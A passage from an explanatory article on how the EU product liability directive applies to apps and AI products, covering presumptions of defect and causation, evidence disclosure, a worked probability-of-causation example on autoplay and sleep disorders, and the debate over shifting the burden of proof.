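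The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If a booking assistant steered a traveller to an overpriced hotel, the traveller would therefore need another legal basis for a claim, while a user with a sleep disorder might be able to claim under the directive.

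The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts have to presume some of these facts in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The defect |
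| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the fact is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. To obtain evidence, the claimant first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court then limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.

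A range of 33% to 100% might make a claim plausible enough for disclosure, even though it wouldn't prove causation. It is less clear whether the range could also support the presumption for excessively difficult cases, because the claimant must show that causation is "likely" and the directive doesn't give a percentage for that word. The range isn't enough if a national court reads "likely" as more than 50%, but if the court accepts a lower probability, the presumption could decide the case.

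Claimants also have to compare the defective product with a version that lacks the defect, because liability under the directive depends on whether the defect caused the harm, and the product may be harmful even without it. Suppose 30% of people develop a sleep disorder with a defective app, 18% with a version that lacks the defect, and 12% without any app. For a user who developed the disorder, the probability that the app caused it is at least 60%, but the lower limit on the probability that the defect caused it is only 40%.

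A platform's logs can help it rebut a presumption of causation. In the earlier case, 18% of users develop a disorder with autoplay and 12% without it. We now assume that autoplay can harm sleep only by leading to heavy use at night. In the logs, 8.75% of users with autoplay and 1.25% of those without it are heavy night-time users. The disorder affects 91% of heavy night-time users and 11% of everyone else.

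Autoplay can't have pushed more than 8.75% of users into heavy night-time use, and 11% of those would have had the disorder anyway. A formula from Dawid and colleagues, which also allows for any users whom autoplay affected in the opposite direction, shows that autoplay caused the disorder in at most 7.9% of users. Since 18% have it, the probability of causation is at most 44%, so the range is now 33% to 44% and the platform has rebutted the presumption.

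Dawid and colleagues note that information about an intermediate step like this can reduce the upper limit but never raises the lower one. It therefore helps only the defendant, who will probably volunteer it when it is favourable. Claimants gain more from data on which types of users were harmed most, and are more likely to need a court order to get it.

### Is it fair to shift the burden?

The first argument for shifting the burden of proof to the company is that it has more of the information. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* argues that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people they injure do, and that this has long obstructed claims involving sophisticated technology. A company that always benefited from an inconclusive range would have a reason to collect less evidence, as with the shopping assistant's logs.

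The opposing argument is that an inconclusive range is not evidence of wrongdoing. If the true probability of causation is 33% but the range extends to 100%, a company that bears the burden of proof will lose unless it can lower the upper limit. Sometimes it can't, because no log records what a particular user would have done without autoplay, and the company then pays because of missing information that it isn't responsible for.

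The directive partly answers this. A company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. When causation is difficult to prove, a court can presume it only if the claimant shows that it is likely. Shifting the burden of proof is easiest to justify when a company has withheld evidence, and hardest when the range is still wide after both sides have disclosed everything. Dawid and colleagues sympathise with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the range is 0.4 to 0.8, but they offer no solution.

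The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, socialist and Green members called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Without new rules, a traveller who lost only money to a biased booking assistant has to rely on other laws, and who bears the burden of an inconclusive range may depend on the country where the traveller sues.
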